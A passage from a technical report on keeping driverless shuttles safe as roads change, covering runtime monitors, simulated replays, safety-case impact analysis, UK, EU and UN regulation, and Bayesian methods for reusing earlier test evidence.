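Some checks test for brittle behaviour directly while the vehicle drives. They alter the live input in a way that should have a known effect, run the driving software on both versions and compare the outputs. For example, a mirror image of an empty road should produce the same steering angle in the opposite direction. If the software steers 3 degrees left for the original and only 1 degree right for the mirror image, at least one answer is wrong, even if the correct angle is unknown.

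MarMot, a monitor that Ayerdi and colleagues published in 2023, uses relations of this kind to estimate how uncertain a driving network is. They tested five relations on a small physical vehicle and a simulated car. Some faults were external, such as fog, and others were internal, such as a network trained on wrongly labelled images. At best, MarMot identified 65% of the external faults and all of the internal ones on the physical vehicle, and 54% and 88% in simulation. Overall, it did as well as or better than the monitors they compared it with.

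Such a check could have warned the shuttle's operator a day before the shuttle actually drifted. On the cloudy Tuesday, the worn line scored 0.53, just above the threshold of 0.5, so hard braking and sideways offset would have been normal. If a check had darkened the image slightly, the score might have fallen below 0.5, and the planned path would have jumped 75 cm towards the cycle track.

The alterations must be ones that should not affect the driving. Mirroring an image of a street puts traffic on the other side of the road, and if the vehicle uses a map, the check has to mirror the map as well. Darkening an image too far hides things that should affect the driving. Each check also needs another run of the network, though the vehicle could do this on a few images a second, or the operator could do it overnight on recordings.

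A network's outputs can also be consistent but wrong. In the paired simulation tests, some models drove into a wall across the road almost every time. A network that ignores a wall in the original image may also ignore it in the mirrored and darkened versions, and the check would then not detect the error.

### Replaying a drive without the change

An alarm at a bend where the paint has worn may have another cause. To test whether the paint is responsible, engineers can rebuild the recorded drive in a simulator. They first replay the drive unchanged several times. If the simulated shuttle doesn't drift as the real one did, the simulation lacks something that mattered and can't be used for the comparison. If it does drift, the engineers restore the paint, leave everything else alone and run it again. They can also add the worn paint to a June drive that went well and see whether the shuttle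 drifts.

When several things changed at once, the engineers need to try the combinations. With invented results from 20 runs of each version, the shuttle's case could look like this:

| Paint | Sun | Runs with a drift |
|---|---|---|
| Worn | Low | 18 of 20 |
| Fresh | Low | 0 of 20 |
| Worn | High | 1 of 20 |
| Fresh | High | 0 of 20 |

Removing either the wear or the low sun almost eliminates the drift, so neither is the sole cause. The operator could repaint the line, or keep the shuttle off that stretch for an hour on sunny evenings until a crew repaints it. If the engineers had tested only the paint, they would not have found the second option.

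The replay has to be closed-loop, so a shuttle that no longer drifts soon leaves the recorded path, and images rebuilt away from that path are less reliable. Other road users still move as they did in the recording, so a cyclist who swerved because the shuttle drifted will swerve in the replay even when the shuttle doesn't drift. The starting point also matters, since Li and colleagues found that an autopilot could behave differently when they started a run partway through a manoeuvre.

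What a vehicle records limits what engineers can test. Selva Kumar's software exports the hazardous scenarios it finds as OpenSCENARIO files, a standard format that mainly describes how vehicles and people move. These files are enough to investigate tailgating, but to investigate worn paint engineers also need the camera images, or measurements good enough to recreate them. TRL notes that raw sensor data take up orders of magnitude more space than lists of objects, and considers it impractical for a regulator to require continuous recording of them. Fleets therefore usually save full sensor data only around events that trigger a recording, so engineers may have no such data to replay for a change in behaviour that triggers none.

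### When the system is confident and wrong

In a silent failure, the system makes a serious error and reports no problem. Most of the monitors above depend on some sign of trouble, such as a low confidence score, an unfamiliar image or a disagreement, and these signs may be absent in a silent failure.

TRL tried to measure this gap in a desk study of slow shuttles and pods. It listed 330 near collisions and other hazardous events and asked which of eight early-warning measures could plausibly detect each one. Distance to other road users and leaving the operational design domain (ODD) each covered 67% of the events. Sudden changes in acceleration covered less than half. None of the eight measures could have worked for 19 events (about 6%), all of them near collisions in which perception had failed. For example, software that hasn't detected a cyclist can't measure how closely the vehicle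 passed them.

The 6% does not measure how often silent failures occur, because the list does not include frequencies. The other 94% is an optimistic figure for coverage, because the team counted an event as covered if a measure could credibly detect it, even if only when the event was severe or the threshold happened to be suitable.

Confidence scores are a weak safeguard. If a detector is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 objects it reports with a score of 0.9 are real. This may not hold in bad weather, so *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) examines the reliability of confidence separately from the number of objects detected. It tests detectors in bad weather after training them only on clear daytime scenes. An object the detector misses has no score, so even well-calibrated scores would not reveal it. Schubert and colleagues make a similar point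 about a pedestrian on a crossing. The important quantity is the probability of a missed detection, but the vehicle can't measure it while driving and has to use substitutes, such as disagreement between several networks or the current weather and speed.

Another response is to change the detection threshold when conditions get worse. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a separate threshold for each kind of weather can recover objects that a fixed detector misses, and how many false detections this adds. With a threshold of 0.45 in low sun, the shuttle would have accepted the worn line, which scored 0.48, but it would also have accepted more cracks and shadows as lines. To switch to that threshold, it would first have had to recognise that the low sun was a problem.

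Running a second system helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In one of Selva Kumar's simulated drives, both systems missed the same bicycle, so comparing their object lists could not reveal the error. Two networks trained on similar images are likely to miss the same objects. A separate braking system that responds to any solid lidar return is less likely to miss them too, though it may brake for steam or a plastic bag.

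Developers have more information after the drive. TRL describes how they process recordings with larger computers and can run them backwards in time. If the vehicle first detects a cyclist at 15 metres, the software can trace the same cyclist back to 60 metres and show that the vehicle missed them for 45 metres. TRL also suggests flagging objects that appear and disappear, change type rapidly or seem to move in impossible ways. These methods will not find an object that both the vehicle and the later analysis miss.

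Operators can also have people review drives that raised no alarm. If a silent failure occurs in one pass in 1,000, a random sample of 300 passes has only a 26% chance of including one. If it occurs in one pass in 50 when the sun is low, a sample of 100 low-sun passes has an 87% chance. Knowing which conditions are likely to cause trouble therefore greatly reduces the reviewing needed, but it doesn't help reviewers find failures whose cause nobody has thought of.

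### TRL's framework and the duty to report

TRL wrote its framework for the UK Department for Transport under the same programme as the HORIBA MIRA work described earlier. The framework covers driverless vehicles on fixed routes or in fixed areas at up to 20 mph (32 km/h), so it would apply to the shuttle. The regulator sets a minimum list of things to monitor, and the manufacturer adds measures that test the assumptions in its own safety case. The operator does its share of the monitoring under a separate safety case for the deployment.

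In service, the vehicle records data when a measure crosses its threshold, and the manufacturer investigates. Leading measures, such as close passes, indicate a higher risk before any harm occurs, while lagging measures, such as airbag activations, record harm or an emergency. Collisions reported to the police and any sign that the safety case no longer holds go to the regulator immediately. The manufacturer sends the regulator totals and trends at regular intervals.

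Because vehicles can't report what they have not detected, the framework also uses outside sources. Staff inspect each vehicle daily, and unexplained damage prompts a search of the recordings since the last inspection. The police pass on reports of offences, and members of the public can call a hotline. TRL gives the example of a vehicle that runs over someone's foot, which both the software and an inspection might miss. TRL also argues that a vehicle should never knowingly break a traffic law, so its violations will be ones that it cannot directly detect. The hotline could bring in many irrelevant complaints, and TRL found no comparable scheme that would show how well it might work.

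The framework leaves the interpretation of data largely to manufacturers, because few people outside these companies understand a particular system well enough. The regulator would audit their procedures instead. This is realistic, but it lets the company with the most to lose decide first whether an event matters. TRL also acknowledges that companies report more freely if nobody uses the reports to blame them, yet the regulator would use the same reports to impose sanctions. It suggests basing sanctions on the risk that remains and treating prompt, voluntary reporting as a mitigating factor.

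These were proposals in 2022. Parliament has since passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which leaves much of the detail of monitoring to later regulations. In the United States, a standing order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA since 2021. According to TRL, the reporting form covers the software version, the weather and road surface, the speed before the crash, injuries and damage, and whether the vehicle was within its ODD. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the vehicle to record events such as emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions, but this requirement alone does not ensure that a regulator receives the data.

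A duty to report crashes does not cover most of the changes in behaviour described in this section. Waymo reported no collisions from the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn, and the shuttle overhung the cycle track without touching anyone. UN proposals summarised by TRL would extend reporting to unplanned lane changes, swerving and interventions by a remote supervisor. To detect a rise in such events at one bend, a regulator would also need to know how many times vehicles passed it without one, which reports on individual incidents do not show.

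## Tracing a change through the safety case

When an operator learns that a road has changed, it has to decide whether its vehicles may keep using it. Repeating every approval test after each change would take too long, but carrying on as before would mean relying on tests done before the road changed. With a good safety case, the operator can look up which test results support each claim, and what must be true of the road and the vehicle for those results to apply. It can then re-examine only the claims that the change affects.

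### What a claim depends on

Take one claim from the shuttle's safety case: at the hospital junction, the shuttle stops at the line and pulls out only when the way is clear. The evidence is 400 test passes in June, all without a fault. Those results support the claim in other months only if several assumptions still hold:

| About | Assumption | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The route | The line is where the map places it | Resurfacing or roadworks |
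| The season | The shuttle can detect crossing traffic 40 metres away | A hedge in full leaf |
| The vehicle | It can brake at 3 m/s² | Worn tyres on a wet road |
| Other people | Drivers behind expect it to stop there | A line so worn that they can't see it |

The assumption about other people is easy to overlook, because the shuttle could stop perfectly by its map and still surprise the driver behind.

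HORIBA MIRA warns that an operator's changes may contradict assumptions that the manufacturer made but perhaps did not write down. Even a known assumption can be too weak for what depends on it. *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) describes the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was unavoidable, but it did not brake. Its designers had suppressed braking in such cases to avoid reacting to false detections, and they assumed that an attentive safety driver would take over. The driver was looking at her phone, and the car's original emergency braking was off. Because the design depended on one person's attention, the assumption that the driver would be attentive needed its own evidence.

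### Matching the design, the deployment and the road

HORIBA MIRA's rule that the operational design domain (ODD) must cover the target operational domain (TOD) works only if the TOD is detailed enough. If a manufacturer designs a vehicle for single-lane roundabouts but not larger ones, and the operator's TOD lists only "roundabouts", nobody can tell whether the route is suitable. The shuttle's ODD and TOD matched, but both omitted the paint contrast that its detector needed. HORIBA MIRA acknowledges that there is no objective measure of the right level of detail. Under its approach, the manufacturer and operator refine both descriptions when a later analysis or test needs more detail.

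To compare the TOD with the road, the operator lists the route's permanent features, including markings and signs, and the temporary ones it can reasonably foresee. The regulator then samples features on the route and checks that the list includes them. HORIBA MIRA gives autumn leaf fall as an example of a condition that varies. It also wants someone to monitor the route in service for changes and omissions.

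An operator can't declare a change out of scope just because it is difficult. Both the ODD and the TOD must include anything the vehicle may foreseeably meet and have to brake or swerve for at once. Heavy rain can stay outside, because the vehicle can stop in a controlled way when rain begins. Roadworks can stay outside only if they are rare enough or the vehicle can detect them early enough to stop before reaching them. Waymo's vehicles repeatedly entered coned-off lanes, even after the company had narrowed their operating conditions, which shows how much can depend on early detection.

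The vehicle's condition belongs in a minimum equipment list, which sets out what must work before a journey can start or continue. HORIBA MIRA includes gradual decline in the list, such as a sensor too dirty or an actuator too worn to perform within tolerance. A manufacturer can define several lists, so a vehicle with one failed sensor may still run in a narrower range of weather.

Most of the whole-vehicle test scenarios must come from the actual route or area and cover every part of it, from every direction of approach, because of what HORIBA MIRA calls "subtle differences" between layouts. Tests in a simulated copy of the route also count if the developer has compared them with real drives. The operator must also keep the copy up to date, because one made in June doesn't show November's leaves and wear.

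### From a change to a decision

An impact analysis starts by describing the change in a way that someone else could check. An engineer can do more with "the stop line's contrast has fallen from 1.5 to 0.5 in both wheel tracks, and the town plans to repaint it in April" than with "the stop line is worn."

The engineer then looks for the assumptions that the change affects. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for an automated truck whose ODD excludes heavy snowfall. It splits the claim that the truck can leave its ODD without unreasonable risk into smaller ones. The truck must measure conditions such as snowfall correctly, recognise from them that it has left its ODD, and then bring itself to a safe stop. Dirt on a sensor would affect the claim about measurement, while a snowbank on the hard shoulder would affect the claim about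 stopping. The general template that Loba and colleagues started from had no claim about carrying out the stop. They had to add one, because without it an engineer would have no stopping claim to trace the snowbank to.

The next task is to find the evidence that rests on the affected assumptions. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose classifying each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain after a change. A safety team would then replace the evidence for invalid and uncertain claims, prioritising them by how critical each claim is and how many resources the new evidence requires. Software could automatically repeat checks that need few resources, and people would review the complex ones.

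Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far built only the part that works before deployment, for a robot that inspects a nuclear store. Their software rewrites part of the safety argument when a formal model or its results change. A worn road would not trigger a rewrite until someone had measured the wear and put it into the model. They also cite earlier work that found that maintaining safety cases is mostly manual, costly and error-prone, and that impact analysis tends to be too pessimistic. For example, an analysis that invalidated every test drive past the worn line could remove nearly all the evidence for the loop.

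The operator should look for the smallest retest that could disprove the affected claim in the safety case. For a worn stop line, that might be a few dozen approaches to one junction in dry, wet and low-sun conditions, with the line at its current contrast.

Finally, the operator chooses a response. Several can apply at once:

| Response | When it is suitable | What it then depends on |
|---|---|---|
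| Continue | The claim has enough support without the lost assumption | The remaining support |
| Restrict operation | A limit on speed, time or place makes the assumption unnecessary | Knowing when and where the limit applies |
| Repair | Someone can restore the earlier condition | A check that the repair worked |
| Update the map or software | The change will last, or the system mishandles it | Tests of the new version |
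| Suspend | An important claim has lost its support and no restriction replaces it | Knowing when it is safe to resume |

The choice between restricting where or when vehicles operate and changing their engineering may shift over time. Under HORIBA MIRA's proposals, a regulator could quickly issue a legally binding notice keeping vehicles away from level crossings or off the road after dusk. The engineering change needed to make the notice unnecessary might take months.

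If a safety performance indicator raised the alarm, the cause may be a badly chosen threshold, so Loba and colleagues distinguish between recalibrating the threshold and changing the argument or the vehicle. This is reasonable, but recalibration is usually much cheaper, so the operator should have to show why the old threshold was wrong. They also say that the argument should never be invalid while vehicles are in service. Monitoring can achieve this only if thresholds are set with enough margin to raise the alarm before an assumption fails.

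### Three changes on the shuttle's loop

In July, an inspection of the loop finds a worn stop line at the hospital junction and a hedge growing over a school sign. The town also gives notice that a contractor will shift a lane for three weeks. With the invented figures below, each change leads to a different decision.

The camera now misses the faded stop line on four approaches in ten, but the software takes the line's position from the map and uses the camera only to correct small errors. To check this, engineers delete the detected line from recordings of 200 approaches and calculate where the shuttle would stop. On average, its front still stops 60 cm short of the line, but the standard deviation rises from 8 to 15 cm. The line is then four standard deviations from the average stopping position, so if the errors follow a normal distribution, about one stop in 30,000 would cross it. Two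 hundred recordings are too few to confirm such a small figure, but they show that the shuttle has a comfortable margin. The operator keeps the shuttle running, asks the town to repaint the line, and monitors the stopping positions.

The same wear could matter more elsewhere. On the Canadian farm route described earlier, lidar positions had an error of 41 cm along the road. With a spread that large, about 7% of stops would cross the line, so the operator would have to restrict or suspend the service there until a crew repaints the markings.

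**The hidden school sign.** The speed limit drops from 30 to 20 km/h when the lights on the sign flash. The map includes the sign but can't show whether the lights are on. The shuttle needs about a second to read the sign, in which it travels 8.3 metres. If it then brakes gently at 1 m/s², it needs another 19.3 metres to slow down:

*(8.33² − 5.56²) / (2 × 1) ≈ 19.3 m*

The shuttle therefore has to see the sign from about 28 metres away. In March it could see it from 60 metres, but in July leaves hide the sign until the shuttle is 12 metres away. One second later, only 3.7 metres remain, and slowing down in that distance would require braking at more than 5 m/s², which could throw standing passengers off their feet.

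The operator restricts the shuttle to 20 km/h on the whole 300-metre stretch, whether or not the lights are flashing, so the shuttle no longer needs to read the sign. The restriction adds 18 seconds to each trip. It can end once someone has cut the hedge and the shuttle again reads the sign from at least 28 metres. Because the hedge will grow back, the operator adds an inspection every May. If the sign had shown a fixed limit, the map would have supplied it and the operator could have continued without a restriction.

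The contractor will move the lane 1.5 metres to the left and narrow it from 3.2 to 2.6 metres. The shuttle would have 25 cm of clearance on each side instead of 55. The works will also close the cycle track, so cyclists will share the lane. The operator's June tests of lane keeping, oncoming traffic and cyclists on this stretch used the old layout, so the change affects all of that evidence. A lower speed would reduce the harm from a mistake but would not help the shuttle choose the right lane.

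The operator therefore suspends driverless service on the stretch. It could add the new layout to the map and test the shuttle there with a safety driver, including with cones missing or out of place. If that takes two weeks, the operator would gain only one week of service, so waiting until the works end may be better. The return to the old layout is another change, since the contractor may leave traces of the temporary lines. The operator should test for this before it resumes driverless service.

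The size of the visible change does not explain these decisions. The leaves changed much less of the scene than the lane shift did, but they hid information that the shuttle could not get elsewhere. The worn line mattered less because the map could replace it.

Decisions can also affect each other. Suppose the contractor moves the stop line back by three metres to give lorries room to turn. The map is then wrong, and the shuttle, which could do without the worn line, has to detect the temporary one that replaces it. The operator should therefore record that the decision to continue depends on the mapped position, so that whoever handles the roadworks knows to reconsider it.

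### Who approves the response

In most companies, a formal process called change control determines who may approve a change and what they must record. TRL's *Change Control* (Perren, 2022) proposes six steps: identify and plan the change, assess its impact, review it, test it, implement it, and monitor it until someone closes it. A change owner takes the change through these steps, while a change manager checks the work and calls a board of the affected parties when necessary.

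TRL wrote the six steps for changes to the national assurance scheme, such as new test scenarios or reporting thresholds, rather than for changes along one route, such as a growing hedge. It expects organisations that write safety cases to have their own change control. The steps would mostly suit the shuttle's operator, but they begin when a person identifies a change, and paint wears off without anyone planning it. The operator would need fixed inspection dates and alarms to start the process, and a named person responsible for each change caused by nature or traffic.

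TRL also suggests asking whether a problem found in one deployment could foreseeably affect others. If the shuttle fails to read a sign behind leaves, the operator should look for similar signs on its other routes before closing the case.

The process can be lighter for minor changes, though TRL warns that this leaves a weaker record. That matters most for decisions to continue, which are easy to leave undocumented because they need no visible action. If an operator accepts ten worn markings one by one because the map covers each of them, the whole loop may come to depend on the map without anyone deciding that it should.

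TRL's *Smart Mobility Living Lab Shared Research Programme* (2019) is the public version of a safety case for trials in the Royal Arsenal development in Greenwich, London. The route was less than a mile long, with a limit of 5 mph (8 km/h). A safety driver, a software engineer and a steward rode in the converted Nissan, and marshals watched for hazards along the route. If conditions went beyond the ODD, the team had to pause the trial and check the requirements. Any update to the driving system had to go through change control.

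The public version lists ten key risks, from collisions with pedestrians to data breaches, and none of them concerns worn markings, seasons or roadworks. That may have been reasonable given the staff on board and the low speed. At 5 mph, a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 3 m/s² stops in about three metres, and the staff could assess a new obstacle when they encountered it. A driverless shuttle has nobody on board to do this, so its operator has to do more of the analysis in advance.

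### When the road changes and the software does not

A manufacturer that changes its driving software usually has to assess the update, and UN Regulation 156 provides a basis for doing so. A faded lane marking does not change the software, so it does not trigger that assessment. Instead, the manufacturer must rely on continuing duties, such as keeping the vehicle within its approved conditions, monitoring it and reporting problems.

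In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 governs the type approval of automated driving systems. Loba and colleagues note that manufacturers must provide a safety argument to obtain approval. The regulation also requires them to monitor and report on vehicles in service. But type approval covers a type of vehicle rather than each street it uses, so a worn line does not by itself reopen it. Member states keep the power to regulate where and how the vehicles operate, so the shuttle's operator would have to check national rules and its local permit for any duty to restrict the route. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation. According to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* (2026), the amendment took effect on 24 March 2026 and provides for cars that park themselves, so it probably changes little for a shuttle on public roads.

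The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses the problem more directly by making a company responsible for ensuring that an authorised vehicle keeps driving safely and legally in the locations and circumstances its authorisation covers. A change to the road could therefore put the company in breach even if its software stayed the same. The Act also provides for English traffic authorities to supply digital information about traffic orders, which could help with planned lane closures. Much of the detail depends on secondary rules. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services from spring 2026. On that timetable, the full scheme does not yet apply in December 2026.

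The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted a regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as Regulation 185 and reports that it covers vehicles including cars, buses and goods vehicles. It also reports that when the forum discussed the drafts in March, Japan's representative explained that they relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This approach suits a changing road better than a single test would, provided the manufacturer monitors the assumptions the change affects.

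Its legal status is less clear. In *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), ERTICO expected it to enter into force in late July, about a month after adoption. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft regulation. Countries normally have six months from notification to object, so it seems more likely to take effect around the start of 2027. A parallel set of global rules, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also includes monitoring and reporting after deployment.

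UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, binding only if a regulator, contract or company policy requires it. Loba and colleagues (2026) cite the 2023 edition as a source for using safety performance indicators to check that claims remain valid. A company that follows the standard would have to react to a breached indicator whether the road or the software had caused the breach.

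There are still gaps between the rules for vehicles and the rules for roads. In 2021, Burton and colleagues pointed out that drivers on British smart motorways had to leave a lane marked with a red X, but the regulation for automated lane keeping did not cover such signs or require vehicles to be able to change lanes. A vehicle could therefore meet the regulation and still be unable to obey a lane closure.

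### Can anyone list the changes that matter?

Brittleness seems to undermine impact analysis altogether, because the analysis starts with a change that someone considers worth describing, and a brittle system may fail after a change that nobody would think to report. Burton and colleagues note that complex systems can respond differently to similar inputs and can pass tipping points into unsafe states. In the simulation tests described earlier, a difference of five metres determined whether Apollo merged safely or hit another car. An engineer tracing that difference through a safety case would probably have dismissed it.

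An operator can monitor the safety case's assumptions instead of trying to list every possible change. The shuttle's operator does not need to foresee wear, sun, leaves and spilled paint separately if it tracks how far the lane detector's score is above its threshold. A fall from 0.8 to 0.53 is a reason to investigate, whatever caused it. This works only for assumptions that someone has identified and the vehicle can measure.

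The operator can also test combinations of conditions before they occur. Suppose it lists 20 conditions on the loop, each either good or bad. There are more than a million combinations, but only 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Simulating each pair and each group of three five times would take 6,650 runs. The pairs would include worn paint with low sun, which caused the shuttle's drift. The method could still miss a failure that depends on the exact degree of wear, and it would not test any condition missing from the list.

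Burton and colleagues distinguish robustness, the ability to cope with foreseen events, from resilience, which they apply to unforeseeable ones. Some restrictions add a little resilience because they help whatever the cause of the problem. For example, the shuttle's braking distance at 20 km/h is less than half what it is at 30 km/h. HORIBA MIRA accepts that some risk from unforeseen events will always remain.

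The objection also applies well beyond impact analysis. If any unnoticed difference could make the shuttle fail, the June tests did not justify its first day in service either, because the light and traffic were already different. The original approval and every later decision to continue depend on the system behaving consistently across small differences. The developer has to show that it does, with tests such as the sweeps and paired scenarios described earlier.

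Impact analysis is therefore more reliable as a reason to restrict a service than as a reason to continue it. Finding that a lane shift has invalidated the tests is a good reason to stop even if the analysis missed other problems, but an engineer who finds no affected claim may simply have an incomplete list. This is a particular risk with a single network that turns images into steering, because no diagram shows which parts of the scene the network uses. For the stop line, the engineers removed the line from the recordings and checked where the shuttle would stop, rather than relying on the design document's description of how the software used the camera.

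## Calculating how much earlier evidence still counts

An impact analysis may show the shuttle's operator that a change has weakened but not refuted the evidence from hundreds of tests passed in June. Several research groups have proposed ways to give such evidence partial weight. Most of these methods concern the failure probability per scenario, the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from its operating conditions.

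### A sum over conditions

The failure probability depends on how often each condition occurs and how often the system fails in it:

*P(failure) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …*

Here each *w* is the share of scenarios in a given condition, and each *r* is the failure rate in that condition. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of a vehicle's driving in winter and 9% in summer. Suppose, using invented rates, that the vehicle fails in 1 in 1,000 adverse scenarios and 1 in 100,000 others.

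| Condition | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 scenarios, summer | Failures per 100,000 scenarios, winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse | 1 in 1,000 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Other | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | | 9.9 | 14.9 |

Moving from summer to winter raises the total by half, although the vehicle drives as well as before in each condition. If worn paint also doubled the failure rate in adverse winter scenarios, the winter total would be 28.9, almost three times the summer total.

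The vehicle could also have a narrow band of failures like those in the parameter sweeps. If it meets this band in 0.1% of scenarios, in both summer and winter, and fails in half of them, the band adds 50 failures per 100,000 scenarios. The totals become about 60 in summer and 65 in winter, and the seasonal rise shrinks from 50% to 8%. If the band existed only in winter, the total would rise from 10 in summer to 65 in winter. A test programme could easily miss the band, because 1,000 random scenarios have a 61% chance of producing no failure from it.

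The sum also limits how much the overall failure rate can rise when a vehicle moves to harder conditions. If the failure rate in each condition stays the same, the overall rate can grow by at most the largest factor by which any condition's share grows. Here that factor is 14/9, or about 1.56, so a vehicle that fails in at most 1 in 10,000 summer scenarios would fail in at most about 1.56 in 10,000 winter ones. There is no such limit if a winter condition, such as snow on the road, never occurred in summer.

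Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, use the same kind of sum to justify stress tests. If difficult scenarios make up a larger share of the tests than of ordinary use, the system should fail less often in use than in the tests. This holds only if the testers have identified the difficult scenarios correctly and each type is as hard in the tests as in use. Rainy drives would not meet the second condition if the test roads had fresh paint and the roads in ordinary use had worn paint.

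### The worst case that the assumptions allow

In practice nobody knows the failure rates. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which describes how likely each possible rate seemed before the tests, and updates it with the test results. The answer can depend heavily on the prior, and few assessors could justify one in full detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, they need to supply only a few statements that they can defend. The calculation then gives the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those statements would produce.

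Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao apply this to a vehicle that has driven without failure in winter and is about to drive in the same city in summer. The software stays the same. They want to know how confident an assessor can be that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Their three constraints on the prior are:

- The assessor is 80% confident that the winter failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.
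- The assessor has the same confidence in the same limit for summer.
- The assessor is 90% confident that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate.

The third constraint links the seasons. It is based on the smaller share of adverse scenarios in summer, but the 90% figure was chosen rather than calculated from the shares.

If the true rates are *x* in winter and *y* in summer, the chance of driving *m* winter and *n* summer scenarios without a failure is:

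*(1 − x)^m × (1 − y)^n*

For any one prior, the calculation multiplies the prior probability of each pair of rates by this chance. The confidence is the total of these products for pairs with a summer rate of at most 1 in 1,000, divided by the total for all pairs.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that 200 failure-free summer scenarios give a worst-case confidence of 0.844 without winter evidence and about 0.899 with 1,000 earlier failure-free winter scenarios. They conclude that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. An operator could therefore do less new summer testing, but each winter scenario counts for only about an eighth of a summer one.

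### Checking the reported confidence

0.899 is supposed to be the lowest result that any permitted prior gives, so a single permitted prior with a lower result would refute it, and the prior below appears to be one. The recalculation in this and the next two subsections is not from the 2026 paper, whose authors have not reviewed it.

| Winter rate | Summer rate | Prior belief | Chance of no failure in 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios | Product |
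|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.7 | 0.887 | 0.621 |
| 1 (always fails) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Just above 1 in 1,000 | The same | 0.1 | 0.301 | 0.030 |
| 0 | Just above 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.819 | 0.082 |

The winter rate is at most 1 in 10,000 in the first and last rows, which together hold 0.8 of the belief. The summer rate is at most 1 in 10,000 in the first two rows, which also hold 0.8. The summer rate is no higher than the winter rate in every row except the last, and those rows hold 0.9. All three constraints are met.

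The products add up to 0.733. Only the first two rows meet the summer target, so the confidence is 0.621/0.733, or 0.847. The true worst case can't be higher than this, so it is well short of 0.899.

The 2026 paper omits its proof and refers to similar proofs in earlier work. In 2021, Salako and colleagues gave a formula for the same three constraints and proved it in a companion report, *Proofs of Conservative Confidence Bounds on PFD, Using Claims of Improved Reliability*. If the system could conceivably have a failure rate of zero, their worst prior has the same form as the one in the table. With the 2026 figures, their formula also gives 0.847.

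The starting figure of 0.844 also seems too high. With no winter scenarios, a permitted prior can assign a probability of 0.8 to a summer failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and 0.2 to a rate just above 1 in 1,000. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the probability of the lower rate rises only to 0.827.

The exchange rate agrees better with the check. Without any winter evidence, an operator would need about 363 failure-free summer scenarios to reach 0.847. With 1,000 winter scenarios, the operator needs only 200 summer ones, a saving of about 160, which is somewhat more than the 120 in the paper.

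### Looking for an unstated assumption

The earlier papers suggest one possible explanation. Under the constraints above, good winter results can reduce confidence in summer. With 200 summer scenarios, the formula gives these worst cases:

| Failure-free winter scenarios | Worst-case confidence in summer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.827 |
| 1 | 0.807 |
| 1,000 | 0.847 |
| 2,200 | 0.858 |
| 10,000 | 0.755 |

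The first winter success lowers the confidence because it rules out the second row of the earlier table, where the vehicle always fails in winter but meets the summer target. Much later, a long run without failures makes the last row more believable. In that row, the vehicle never fails in winter but misses the summer target, and the three constraints allow it.

Salako and colleagues found the same pattern for a vehicle moving between two cities. An assessor who is 90% confident that the fatality rate is at most 1 per 10 billion miles would need 75.5 million miles without a fatality to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 per 100 million miles. Evidence from the first city can reduce the mileage needed in the second, sometimes to zero, but beyond a certain point more of that evidence increases the required mileage again.

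*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) proposes a stronger condition, called unconditional improvement, to remove this effect. In the seasonal example, the assessor would have to be 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, whatever the winter failure rate is. Comparing the shares of adverse scenarios in the two seasons could justify this. If each driving condition keeps its failure rate and adverse scenarios are harder, a smaller adverse share lowers the total failure rate however safe the vehicle is. With 200 summer scenarios, the worst case under unconditional improvement approaches 0.915 as winter evidence accumulates.

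That limit is high enough to allow 0.899, so the 2026 calculation might have used this condition without stating it. But after only 1,000 winter scenarios, the condition still permits a prior that gives 0.873:

| Winter rate | Summer rate | Prior belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.72 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Just above 1 in 1,000 | 0.08 |
| Just above 1 in 1,000 | The same, or slightly higher one time in ten | 0.111 |
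| Almost 1 | 1 in 10,000, or higher than the winter rate one time in ten | 0.089 |

The stronger condition also leaves the worst case with no winter evidence at 0.827, so it does not explain 0.844 either.

The published example may therefore depend on some other constraint, or its confidence figures may be too high. A computer search that missed the worst prior would make them too high, since every other prior gives a higher figure, but the paper contains no evidence that this happened. Until the proof or the code is published, an operator should use the 2021 formula or do its own calculation.

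### From summer to winter

Even when corrected, the example covers the easier direction. The shuttle's operator faces the harder one, because it has evidence from June and wants to run in November, when it would expect the failure rate to rise. Suppose it is only 10% confident that winter is no worse, keeps the other two constraints, and has 1,000 failure-free summer scenarios and 200 winter ones. A prior that meets these constraints can then give a confidence of 0.80 in the winter target. The 200 winter scenarios alone would support 0.827, so the summer evidence adds nothing useful by this method.

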